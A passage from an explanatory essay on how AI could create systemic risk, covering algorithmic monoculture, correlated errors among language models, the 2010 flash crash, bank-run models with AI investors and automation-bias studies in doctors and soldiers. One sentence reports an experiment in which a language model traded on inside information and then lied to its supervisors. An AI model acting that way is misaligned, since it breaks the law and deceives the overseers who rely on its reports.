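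But a firm that picks more accurately also leaves a worse pool for its rival, and neither firm considers this harm when choosing between the algorithm and human evaluators. At some levels of accuracy, each firm therefore does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

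The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and one common model of error, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The loss disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough, and it never arises under one standard model of ranking errors. With 15 candidates and another type of error, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. The general proof covers only two firms.

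*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on the damage. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) With any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice, the people hired when every firm acts in its own interest are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement.

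The proof starts from the candidates the firms would hire under that best arrangement. If other firms have already hired candidates worth at least half of the best total, the claim is true. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of that total are still available when their intended firm's turn comes. The firms could then get at least that much value, on average, if each switched to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

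This guarantee holds only if every source of advice is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. If a source is biased enough to fail this condition, the loss has no fixed limit. Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring, and it does rule out a total loss, but losing half the value of its decisions would still be serious for a hospital.

These results support the third premise only weakly. They show that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of ordinary decisions, but slightly worse hiring is much less serious than the failure of a whole system. The results also fit the claim that AI amplifies existing weaknesses, because Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people whose judgements are highly correlated miss good candidates in the same way.

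### Different models with the same mistakes

An institution worried about monoculture could choose a different model from its neighbours. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference that makes. They collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. Two good models often agree because both are right, so agreement on wrong answers is a better sign of a shared weakness.

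On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

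Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Institutions that each buy the best model on the market may therefore become more alike as the models improve.

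Two other studies also found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer, but on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 chose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

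These figures overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessers. A mistake in the answer key would make several correct models appear to share an error. Exam questions are also a poor proxy for decisions about patients or loans.

The figures also compare models with chance, but the second premise needs a comparison with the people the models replace. People make correlated errors too. Recruiters, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison with people, by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. That is suggestive, but creative tasks have no wrong answers, so the result doesn't measure shared errors.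 Ten hospitals using ten different models might still err together no more often than ten hospitals relying on ten doctors from the same medical school.

The measurements are more useful as a warning against relying on a majority vote among several models as a safeguard. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer did not always win the vote. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain part of the gap, though a vote among 15 models with independent errors would normally have corrected many of their mistakes.

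Using one model to check another has a similar flaw. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If a bank pays a second company to check the first company's model, the check may miss mistakes that both companies' models make, much as *Challenger*'s backup seal failed in the same cold as the main one.

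### Rejection by every system

People can suffer from shared errors even if no institution notices anything wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the story of Kyle Behm, from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Firm after firm rejected his job applications, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

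Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with real résumés and job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the rest.

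Random ranking is a generous baseline because it also gives interviews to plainly unsuitable people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the excluded fifth may have deserved rejection.

Hedden and Raghavan raise a more basic objection, which carries some weight because Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten. Similarly, a single algorithm could rank every member of a minority at the bottom, but a group can also miss out under separate algorithms if its members come second everywhere.

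A second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with more applicants than posts, supports part of this defence. When all firms used the same model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The firms as a group hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They hired best when each used one of the latest models, which had more errors in common than a random selection but were accurate enough to make up for it.

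The argument from a fixed number of jobs is weaker for loans. A lender can refuse more borrowers this month than last, so a fault that all lenders share can increase the total number refused. The harm could also be systemic. If every lender cut off credit to one trade on the same day, sound businesses could fail and leave their suppliers unpaid, whereas a labour market that wrongly rejects the same people still fills its posts.

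### Testing and repairing a shared system

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm can make discrimination and other faults easier to find and correct, because outcomes depend directly on a single ranking. When firms use different algorithms, outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

Suppose a regulator has enough staff to test one model thoroughly and remove nine tenths of its errors. If all ten institutions share that model, each one's error rate falls from 1% to 0.55%, and joint failures fall from one day in 200 to one in 2,000. If each has its own model, the same work lowers the error rate at only one institution. The average number of errors across all ten then falls from 0.1 a day to 0.0955, compared with 0.055 if they share a model.

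With these illustrative numbers, sharing is better unless a joint failure does more than about 90 times the harm of a single error. Ten poor hires on the same day would not do that much harm, but losing every emergency department in a city might.

The argument holds only if somebody finds the fault and the repair works. CrowdStrike could reach all its customers at once, which is how the faulty update spread, but the repair still had to happen one machine at a time. A supplier that hosts its own model can correct it for all customers in a single step, but a faulty change would also reach all of them at once.

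A shared system may also produce less of the evidence that would reveal its mistakes. If ten hospitals all follow the treatment that one model recommends, none of them learns how its patients would have done on the alternative. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people who chose in turn between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. An unlucky early run could make everyone abandon the better option, and then nobody collected the results that would have corrected the mistake. This happened less often when people were split into separate groups that saw only their own group's results, and less often still with more groups. Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of evidence perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture.

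One possible solution is to combine many separate judgements into a shared one. In another of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms that used the average of everyone's estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each relied on its own estimate, and both groups did better than firms that shared a single estimate. But the simulation assumed that the firms' errors were independent, and the tests of language models suggest that real firms' errors would not be. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that anyone would pay to collect the separate data this would require.

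### Disruptions that accumulate

Repair matters even more to the hypothesis that AI could make society as a whole vulnerable to collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the more familiar "decisive" view, an extremely capable AI does this in one sudden event. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks, misinformation, mass surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next.

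Kasirzadeh considers outcomes far worse than a banking crisis, but the same mechanism could work on a smaller scale. In Bernanke's terms, the earlier disruptions create the vulnerability and the final shock is only the trigger. In the cascade calculation, each disruption would raise R slightly.

Parts of the mechanism are plausible. Cecchetti and colleagues note that if an AI system running a power grid or telephone network failed, it could stop digital payments and trading, turning a technical fault into a financial crisis. Kolt and colleagues add that seemingly unrelated faults can share a cause. They cite evidence that models which produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice in other settings, so a hospital and a software company using the same model could have different problems with the same cause.

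Neither paper shows that disruptions have been accumulating. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. But they recorded the literature's claims without judging their plausibility. Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the review, which cites her paper, so it offers her hypothesis little independent support.

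The hypothesis also holds only if the damage from each disruption outlasts the repairs. A company hit by the CrowdStrike outage might have come out weaker, because it lost money and customers, or stronger, because it discovered how much it depended on one supplier and arranged a backup. High-reliability organisations try to learn from every near miss. If most institutions do the same, a series of small disruptions could make a large one less likely.

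Kasirzadeh does not say how much disruption a society can absorb before it reaches the critical point, though she suggests that experts could estimate this threshold from past trends and continuous monitoring. Without a threshold, her hypothesis is equally consistent with a calm decade and a collapse. Researchers could make it testable by recording how long hospitals, payment systems and power grids take to recover from disturbances of similar size. If recovery took longer each year as institutions relied more on AI, that would be evidence of accumulating damage, while steady or shorter recovery times would be evidence against it.

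## Speed in market crashes and bank runs

A failure that spreads quickly may do all its damage before anyone can begin to repair it. Intervention time is the time people need to notice a failure, understand it and stop it. At Three Mile Island, about two hours passed before anyone saw what was wrong. Financial markets can collapse and recover in a fraction of that time, and could already do so before any bank used a language model.

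### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. According to a joint report that September by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, prices had been falling all day because investors were worried about Greek government debt, and fewer buyers than usual were available. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The fund used a program that sold at a fixed 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

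The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions for long. By 2:41 these firms had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell as well. Soon they were mostly trading contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

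The E-mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes after 2:41, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares also crashed. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after sharp price movements so that staff could check for errors. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The Dow Jones index, which had been down by almost 1,000 points, closed about 3% lower for the day.

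### What the programs contributed

The regulators blamed a large automatic sale in a market with few buyers. The exchange objected that the fund's orders had made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that had added to the selling pressure that day.

The same fund had sold as many contracts some months earlier, and there was no crash. That sale took more than five hours and used human traders as well as programs that took account of price and time. This suggests the speed of the sale mattered, but the market was also much more nervous on 6 May, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the damage came from speed.

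The best-known academic study, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues published in 2017, used records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders in the E-mini did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. Their programs continued to hold small positions briefly and pass them on, which is harmless as long as someone eventually wants to keep the contracts. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the study as evidence that simple programs made the crash worse by withdrawing from the market together, but that describes what happened in individual shares better than what happened in the E-mini.

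The crash fits Perrow's account of how systems fail. The fund's rule and the high-frequency traders' habits were each reasonable alone, but together they formed a feedback loop that neither side had planned. The fund's program followed a fixed rule, so none of this required AI. The crash is therefore evidence that speed makes harm through old weaknesses more likely or more severe (the third premise), but not that AI increases speed (the second).

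### How much speed matters

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, which took regulators almost five months. It helped because it broke the feedback loop and gave buy orders time to arrive. The harm stopped when the exchange loosened the coupling, even though the same programs were running before and after the pause. The fourth premise predicts this, although a single event cannot rule out that prices were about to turn anyway.

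Faster failures do more damage only up to a point. Imagine that customers want to withdraw a quarter of a bank's deposits, at a steady rate, and that the central bank needs four hours to arrange an emergency loan:

| Time over which customers withdraw | Deposits lost before the loan arrives |
|---|---|
| Ten days | 0.4% |
| Ten hours | 10% |
| One hour | 25% |
| One minute | 25% |

A crash or bank run that takes one hour instead of ten days leaves no time to help, so shortening it further to one minute makes no difference.

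Trading in shares and futures had already passed that point by 2010. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, a speech she gave in May as a US Federal Reserve governor, Cook (2026) described conventional trading programs as simple, rigid rules that operate at nanosecond frequencies. A language model takes far longer than that to write a sentence. AI adds to these markets the ability to learn from experience, adapt to conditions and interpret text such as news reports. It can increase speed much more where people still make the decisions, such as when a company treasurer decides whether to move cash out of a bank.

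Speed is also a poor guide to how bad a crisis will be. The flash crash was over in half an hour and did not bring down a bank, whereas the crisis of 2007–09 unfolded over many months and did far more harm. *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025) traces one chain of events from that crisis. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a money market fund could no longer repay investors the full dollar they expected for each share. Investors pulled their money from such funds, which then stopped buying the short-term debt that car finance companies used to fund their loans. Car sales plummeted, and unemployment in Michigan rose above 14% in 2009. People had days or weeks to react at each step, but they could not easily replace the lost funding.

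### A model of investors who run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann's model concerns this kind of withdrawal. They adapted it from a 1998 model of attacks on currencies by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Every investor makes one choice after a shock. To run means to sell assets or withdraw funding, and to stay means to do neither. The model uses these quantities:

- a is the share of investors who run, from 0 to 1.
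- θ is the system's resilience. A crisis occurs if a is at least as large as θ, so a system with θ = 0.3 fails once 30% of investors run.
- c is the cost of staying, such as the interest on money borrowed to hold an investment.
- b is what an investor who stays receives if there is no crisis, and it is larger than c.

Running brings a payoff of 0. Staying brings b − c if the system survives and −c if it does not.

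Investors do not know θ exactly or what the others will do. Each receives a private signal, which is an estimate of θ with some error, and runs if the signal falls below a certain level. An investor whose signal is exactly at that level cannot tell whether most others have seen higher or lower signals, so every value of a from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance that the share of investors who run is below θ is then θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. This equals the payoff from running when θ = c/b, which is the crisis threshold, θ*. A system collapses if its resilience is below this threshold and survives if it is above.

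If c/b is 0.6, staying is worthwhile only when the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least 60%, and any system with resilience (θ) below 0.6 fails. Some of these systems could have survived. At θ = 0.5, for example, nobody would lose anything if fewer than half the investors ran, but more than half run because each fears that the others will.

### Better signals and shared signals

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest three ways in which AI changes this picture. One is that AI processes data better than people do, which makes private signals more precise. This leaves the threshold at c/b, since the error in the signals does not appear in that formula. But it changes how many investors run on either side of the threshold. The table below assumes that c/b is 0.6 and that errors of every size up to a maximum are equally likely:

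| Resilience θ | Outcome | Share who run if signals are off by up to 0.1 | Share who run if signals are off by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | System survives | 35% | None |
| 0.55 | Crisis | 85% | Everyone |

With poor signals, a third of investors leave a system that survives, and some stay in one that fails. With good signals, nobody leaves needlessly, but when a run comes, everyone leaves. Good signals also mean less warning of a run. As the system's resilience declines from 0.65 to 0.55, withdrawals build up visibly if signals are poor, but jump from no investors to all of them if signals are good.

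Danielsson and Uthemann also assume that AI makes public information, which all investors share, more precise relative to private information, because AI systems often share data and designs. If public information becomes precise enough, the model has more than one possible outcome. In the extreme case where all investors know that θ is 0.8, each does best by doing what they expect the others to do. The system survives if they all expect the others to stay and fails if they all expect the others to run, and either expectation proves correct. A system that was safely above the threshold of 0.6 can now collapse, and its resilience alone does not determine whether it will.

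These two mechanisms have opposite effects. Better private signals keep investors' decisions tied to the system's condition, while better public signals let them coordinate on a run that its condition did not make necessary. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI improves private or shared information more. Danielsson and Uthemann assume it is shared information. Kim and colleagues' finding that language models make correlated errors gives this assumption some support, but those models were answering exam questions, and a bank's trading model may also use data that no rival has.

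### A faster exit

The third mechanism is speed, which adds two more symbols. Let m be the share of investors that are AI systems, and p the chance that a human who tries to run gets out in time. An AI system always gets out. A human who fails to get out receives the same payoff as one who stayed. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − m)p + m].

The part in square brackets is the largest share of investors who can actually leave. With no AI and p = 0.5, only half of them escape even if everyone tries, so the share who get out could be anything from 0 to 0.5. An investor will still stay only if the chance of survival is at least 60%, and 60% of the range from 0 to 0.5 lies below 0.3. Resilience of 0.3 is therefore enough. As the AI share rises, more investors can get out and the system needs more resilience to survive:

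| AI share m | Largest share who can leave | Crisis threshold θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A system with resilience of 0.4 would survive with human investors alone but fail if AI replaced half of them. If every level of resilience from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the chance of a crisis would rise from 30% in the first row to 60% in the last.

Investors who are too slow to withdraw their money are stuck, but they unintentionally protect the system because fewer withdrawals reach the bank or market. Danielsson and Uthemann show that each increase in m raises the threshold in proportion to (c/b)(1 − p), so the effect depends on how often people are too slow. If p is already 0.9 because customers can move money by phone, replacing every human with AI raises the threshold only from 0.54 to 0.60.

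### What the results rest on

The model's assumptions determine the direction of the speed result. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI always manages to withdraw and people sometimes do not, and that each successful withdrawal brings a crisis closer, so the threshold must rise with the AI share. The model is still useful because it shows what the effect depends on, and someone could measure p from the records of past runs.

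The formula also keeps p fixed as AI spreads, but people's chances of escape would probably fall if the fastest investors took the available cash or the last good prices. If half the investors were AI and p fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold would be 0.36 instead of 0.45. A crisis would be less likely than the formula implies, but more of the people caught in one would fail to escape.

Danielsson and Uthemann describe the speed mechanism as preemption, in which investors hurry to act before others do, and they warn that crises that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Both ideas are plausible, but the model includes neither the order in which investors act nor the time a crisis takes, since every investor decides once and at the same time. It also leaves out the central bank, so it cannot show how much harm comes from the central bank having less time to respond.

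The model cannot show whether AI creates new vulnerabilities. With private signals, the threshold never rises above c/b, so a system more resilient than that survives however many investors are AI. This matches what the fourth premise predicts when the old vulnerability is absent. But a crisis in this model can happen only if too many investors run, so its assumptions already rule out any new route to collapse.

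### Calmer days and worse crises

Danielsson and Uthemann conjecture that AI will probably lower day-to-day volatility while making extreme events more likely. The same AI systems that steady prices after a small disturbance by buying when prices are low would all leave the market after a severe one. The paper does not derive this formally, and could not have, because its model has no prices. More precise signals have a similar effect in the model, however, since needless withdrawals disappear and everyone withdraws in a real run.

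Danielsson and Uthemann cite research on an older form of automation, algorithmic trading, which generally made it easier to buy and sell under normal conditions, although high-frequency traders struggled when many assets suffered shocks at once. They expect a larger gap between normal and crisis performance with AI, because it learns from past data and every crisis differs in its details. Institutions would come to trust AI because it made good decisions in ordinary times, and they would let it make more important decisions. In a crisis unlike anything in its data, its advice would matter most and be least reliable. Human experts also do badly in unprecedented crises, though, so this makes AI worse than people only if it fails more often or if more institutions follow the same bad advice.

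The conjecture will be hard to test because crises are rare. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) report in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, a country has about a 79% chance of going ten years without one. If AI doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 62%. A regulator could therefore learn very little from a calm decade about whether AI had made crises more frequent. Falling volatility would be equally consistent with the conjecture and with the view that markets had become safer.

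### Whether language models follow the crowd

Researchers can run experiments much more often than crises occur. In their 2025 paper *Taming the Animal Spirits*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen of the Richmond Fed and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board tested language models by repeating classic laboratory studies of herding. In such studies, traders act one after another. Each receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the hint and copying the others.

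According to Cook's summary, the language models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied more on data and analysis than on the general trend. She concluded that AI could lead to fewer bubbles. This is evidence against a simple version of the third premise, in which AI always strengthens the herd instinct. But Hansen and Lee also found that the models could be made to herd if they were explicitly told to maximise profit and copying others was the profitable choice. Small changes in instructions may therefore matter a great deal, and most financial firms would presumably tell their models to maximise profit.

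Even a model that never herds in this sense could join a bank run. In the herding experiments, other people's trades are clues to what the asset is worth. In a run, other depositors' withdrawals also determine what happens to the investor's own money. Suppose an AI system is sure that a bank made sound loans, but it expects 70% of depositors to leave and knows that the bank will fail if half do. Staying would then be a mistake, however good the loans are. Danielsson and Uthemann similarly argued in 2023 that AI systems facing one another would probably have the same trouble with preemptive runs as people do, because such runs happen even when everyone is fully rational.

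Experiments with other trading and pricing programs found different problems. Danielsson and Uthemann cite one in which simple learning algorithms learned to keep prices high together, without being told to, by responding to prices they could all see. In another, a language model told to trade profitably and obey securities law traded on inside information, then lied about it to its supervisors. The first result is more relevant to speed because it shows that programs can coordinate without communicating. But those algorithms learned by playing the same game repeatedly, and real crises are too rare for investors to learn that way.

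A closer test would have language models play the run-or-stay game itself and vary the share of AI players between trials. Researchers could see whether the models run at the point the formula predicts, and whether using the same model for every player produces more complete runs than using a mixture.

### Where AI already moves money

These mechanisms cannot have much effect until financial firms let AI act without waiting for approval. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2025 that firms were only beginning to explore generative AI for their core functions. Six months later, Cook reported that firms had started with compliance, call centres and back-office work. A survey in HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität* found that 86% of financial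 firms used AI but did not yet regard it as critical to their business.

In late 2026, the evidence was still mixed. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr said in November that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet widespread. That same month, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority issued guidance on AI agents to the firms it supervises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that banks now use agents to start transactions, move money and make investment decisions, but gives no figures. These statements can both be true if a few banks have gone much further than the rest. For trading, the second premise is mostly a prediction about the near future.

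### Bank runs before and after AI agents

Bank deposits are the clearest case in which people's slowness to act still protects the financial system. A bank lends money for years but promises depositors that they can withdraw theirs at any time. It can keep that promise because most people leave their money where it is, even if another bank pays slightly more.

That protection had weakened before anyone used AI agents. In September 2008, customers of the US bank Washington Mutual withdrew about $17 billion over ten days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. It had not arranged in advance to borrow enough from the Federal Reserve, and regulators closed it the next morning. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* attributes much of the speed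 to phone banking and social media. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were also unusually alike, since many were technology companies with the same investors, and most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit.

In the model's terms, phones had already raised p. Software agents would remove the remaining delay, the time a customer takes to hear the news, decide what to do and open the app. In a speech on 16 November, Barr (2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*) said that an agent could spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to step in.

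This is a forecast, and Barr did not describe any run that agents had started. He did report in the same speech that large banks had already found agents trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks could not verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had agreed. He did not name the banks or say how often this had happened. The reports show that some customers, or perhaps criminals, already send agents to banks, but not that enough money would move at once to endanger a bank.

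The survey figure published with the Federal Reserve's financial stability report the week before also needs careful reading, because it measures how worried people in finance are about AI in general and is little evidence about runs in particular. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 87% of the people surveyed named AI as a salient risk, but their concerns included cyber attacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. A crash in AI shares could do great damage without any machine making a decision.

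### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has focused more on markets. In June 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and that they might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that as agents spread through payments, trading and investment services, they could increase volatility and pressure on firms' cash if many of them responded to similar information or interacted across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

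These warnings are also forecasts, and they describe the same mechanism as Barr's, in which similar systems receive the same information and act on it together. Agreement among central banks shows that their officials find the argument convincing, but the warnings are not independent evidence for it, especially since the officials read one another's reports and much of the same research.

### Deposits that only looked stable

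Barr's example of an agent that looks for better interest rates is more unusual than his example of one that detects trouble, because customers have always run from banks they thought would fail. Agents chasing slightly higher rates could drain deposits from a healthy bank even if no customer was afraid. If that bank then had to sell assets at a loss to pay depositors, it would become weak, and other agents would have good reason to withdraw money too.

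The weakness would be an old one, but an inspector might not notice that it had grown worse. International liquidity rules assume that a bank will lose only around 3% to 10% of most household deposits in a month of severe stress. Those figures reflect how people have behaved in the past. If a fifth of a bank's customers gave their AI agents permission to move money freely, the bank's accounts and deposit terms would stay the same, but it could lose more in an hour than the rules assume it would lose in a month. A regulator would need to know how many customers had given this permission, which balance sheets don't show.

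Agents could also make some runs less likely. An agent that understood deposit insurance could divide a company's cash among several banks, keeping each account below the insured limit, so the company would have no reason to withdraw its money if one bank got into trouble. Had Silicon Valley Bank's customers done this, far fewer of them would have needed to withdraw their money in March 2023. An agent might also check a rumour before acting on it, which frightened customers often do not do. Agents' effect on a run, whether to calm it or worsen it, would then depend partly on how much of their customers' money was already insured.

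## Automation and human reliance on machine judgement

People can fail to stop a harmful process even when they have years to do it. They may trust the machine that runs the process, no longer know how to do the machine's work, or lack the power to overrule it. Automation can cause all three problems, and it did so long before AI.

### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate a process because they think people are slow and unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine. They leave the rest to a human operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

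Automation makes it harder for operators both to monitor a process and to take it over. People cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour without missing things. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and a sense of the current state of the process that comes from running it. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. If the machine uses more information than a person can, and uses it faster, the operator cannot check its steps and can only judge whether the result looks reasonable.

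Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training. She also warned that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

AI extends people's reliance on automation from the control of valves and temperatures to diagnosis, lending and welfare, where a mistake may never set off an alarm. Suppose that software misses a tumour on a scan and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. If she would have seen the tumour without the software, the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It may help to have her record her own reading before she sees the software's result. If years of working with the software have left her unable to spot such tumours, the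 cause is loss of skill, and she needs regular practice without it. She may also have seen the tumour but reported the scan as clear because hospital rules did not let her overrule the software. In that case the cause is loss of authority, and training will not help until the rules change.

### When people change their answers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were also told whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested. In reality, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

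In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But about half the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and these rates measure how much AI influenced people rather than how often it misled them.

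A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the two by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. The comparison covered only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

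Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials, so excessive trust was the less common mistake. However, some people who kept a wrong answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task in practice, scoring 77% against the public's 52%, and they took the test three years later. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert. Bainbridge's argument about watching a quiet display would predict these errors.

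### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial to test whether faulty AI advice would mislead doctors despite their expertise and what they stand to lose from a mistake. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others.

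The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did allow this comparison, and wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached unaided. Both studies concern the effects of wrong advice. The harm in a hospital also depends on how often the advice is wrong, and few hospitals would keep a program that was wrong in half of all cases.

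Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that a program made on its own rather than planting them. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them. The doctors judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

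Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Of their 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Doctors did so in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it.

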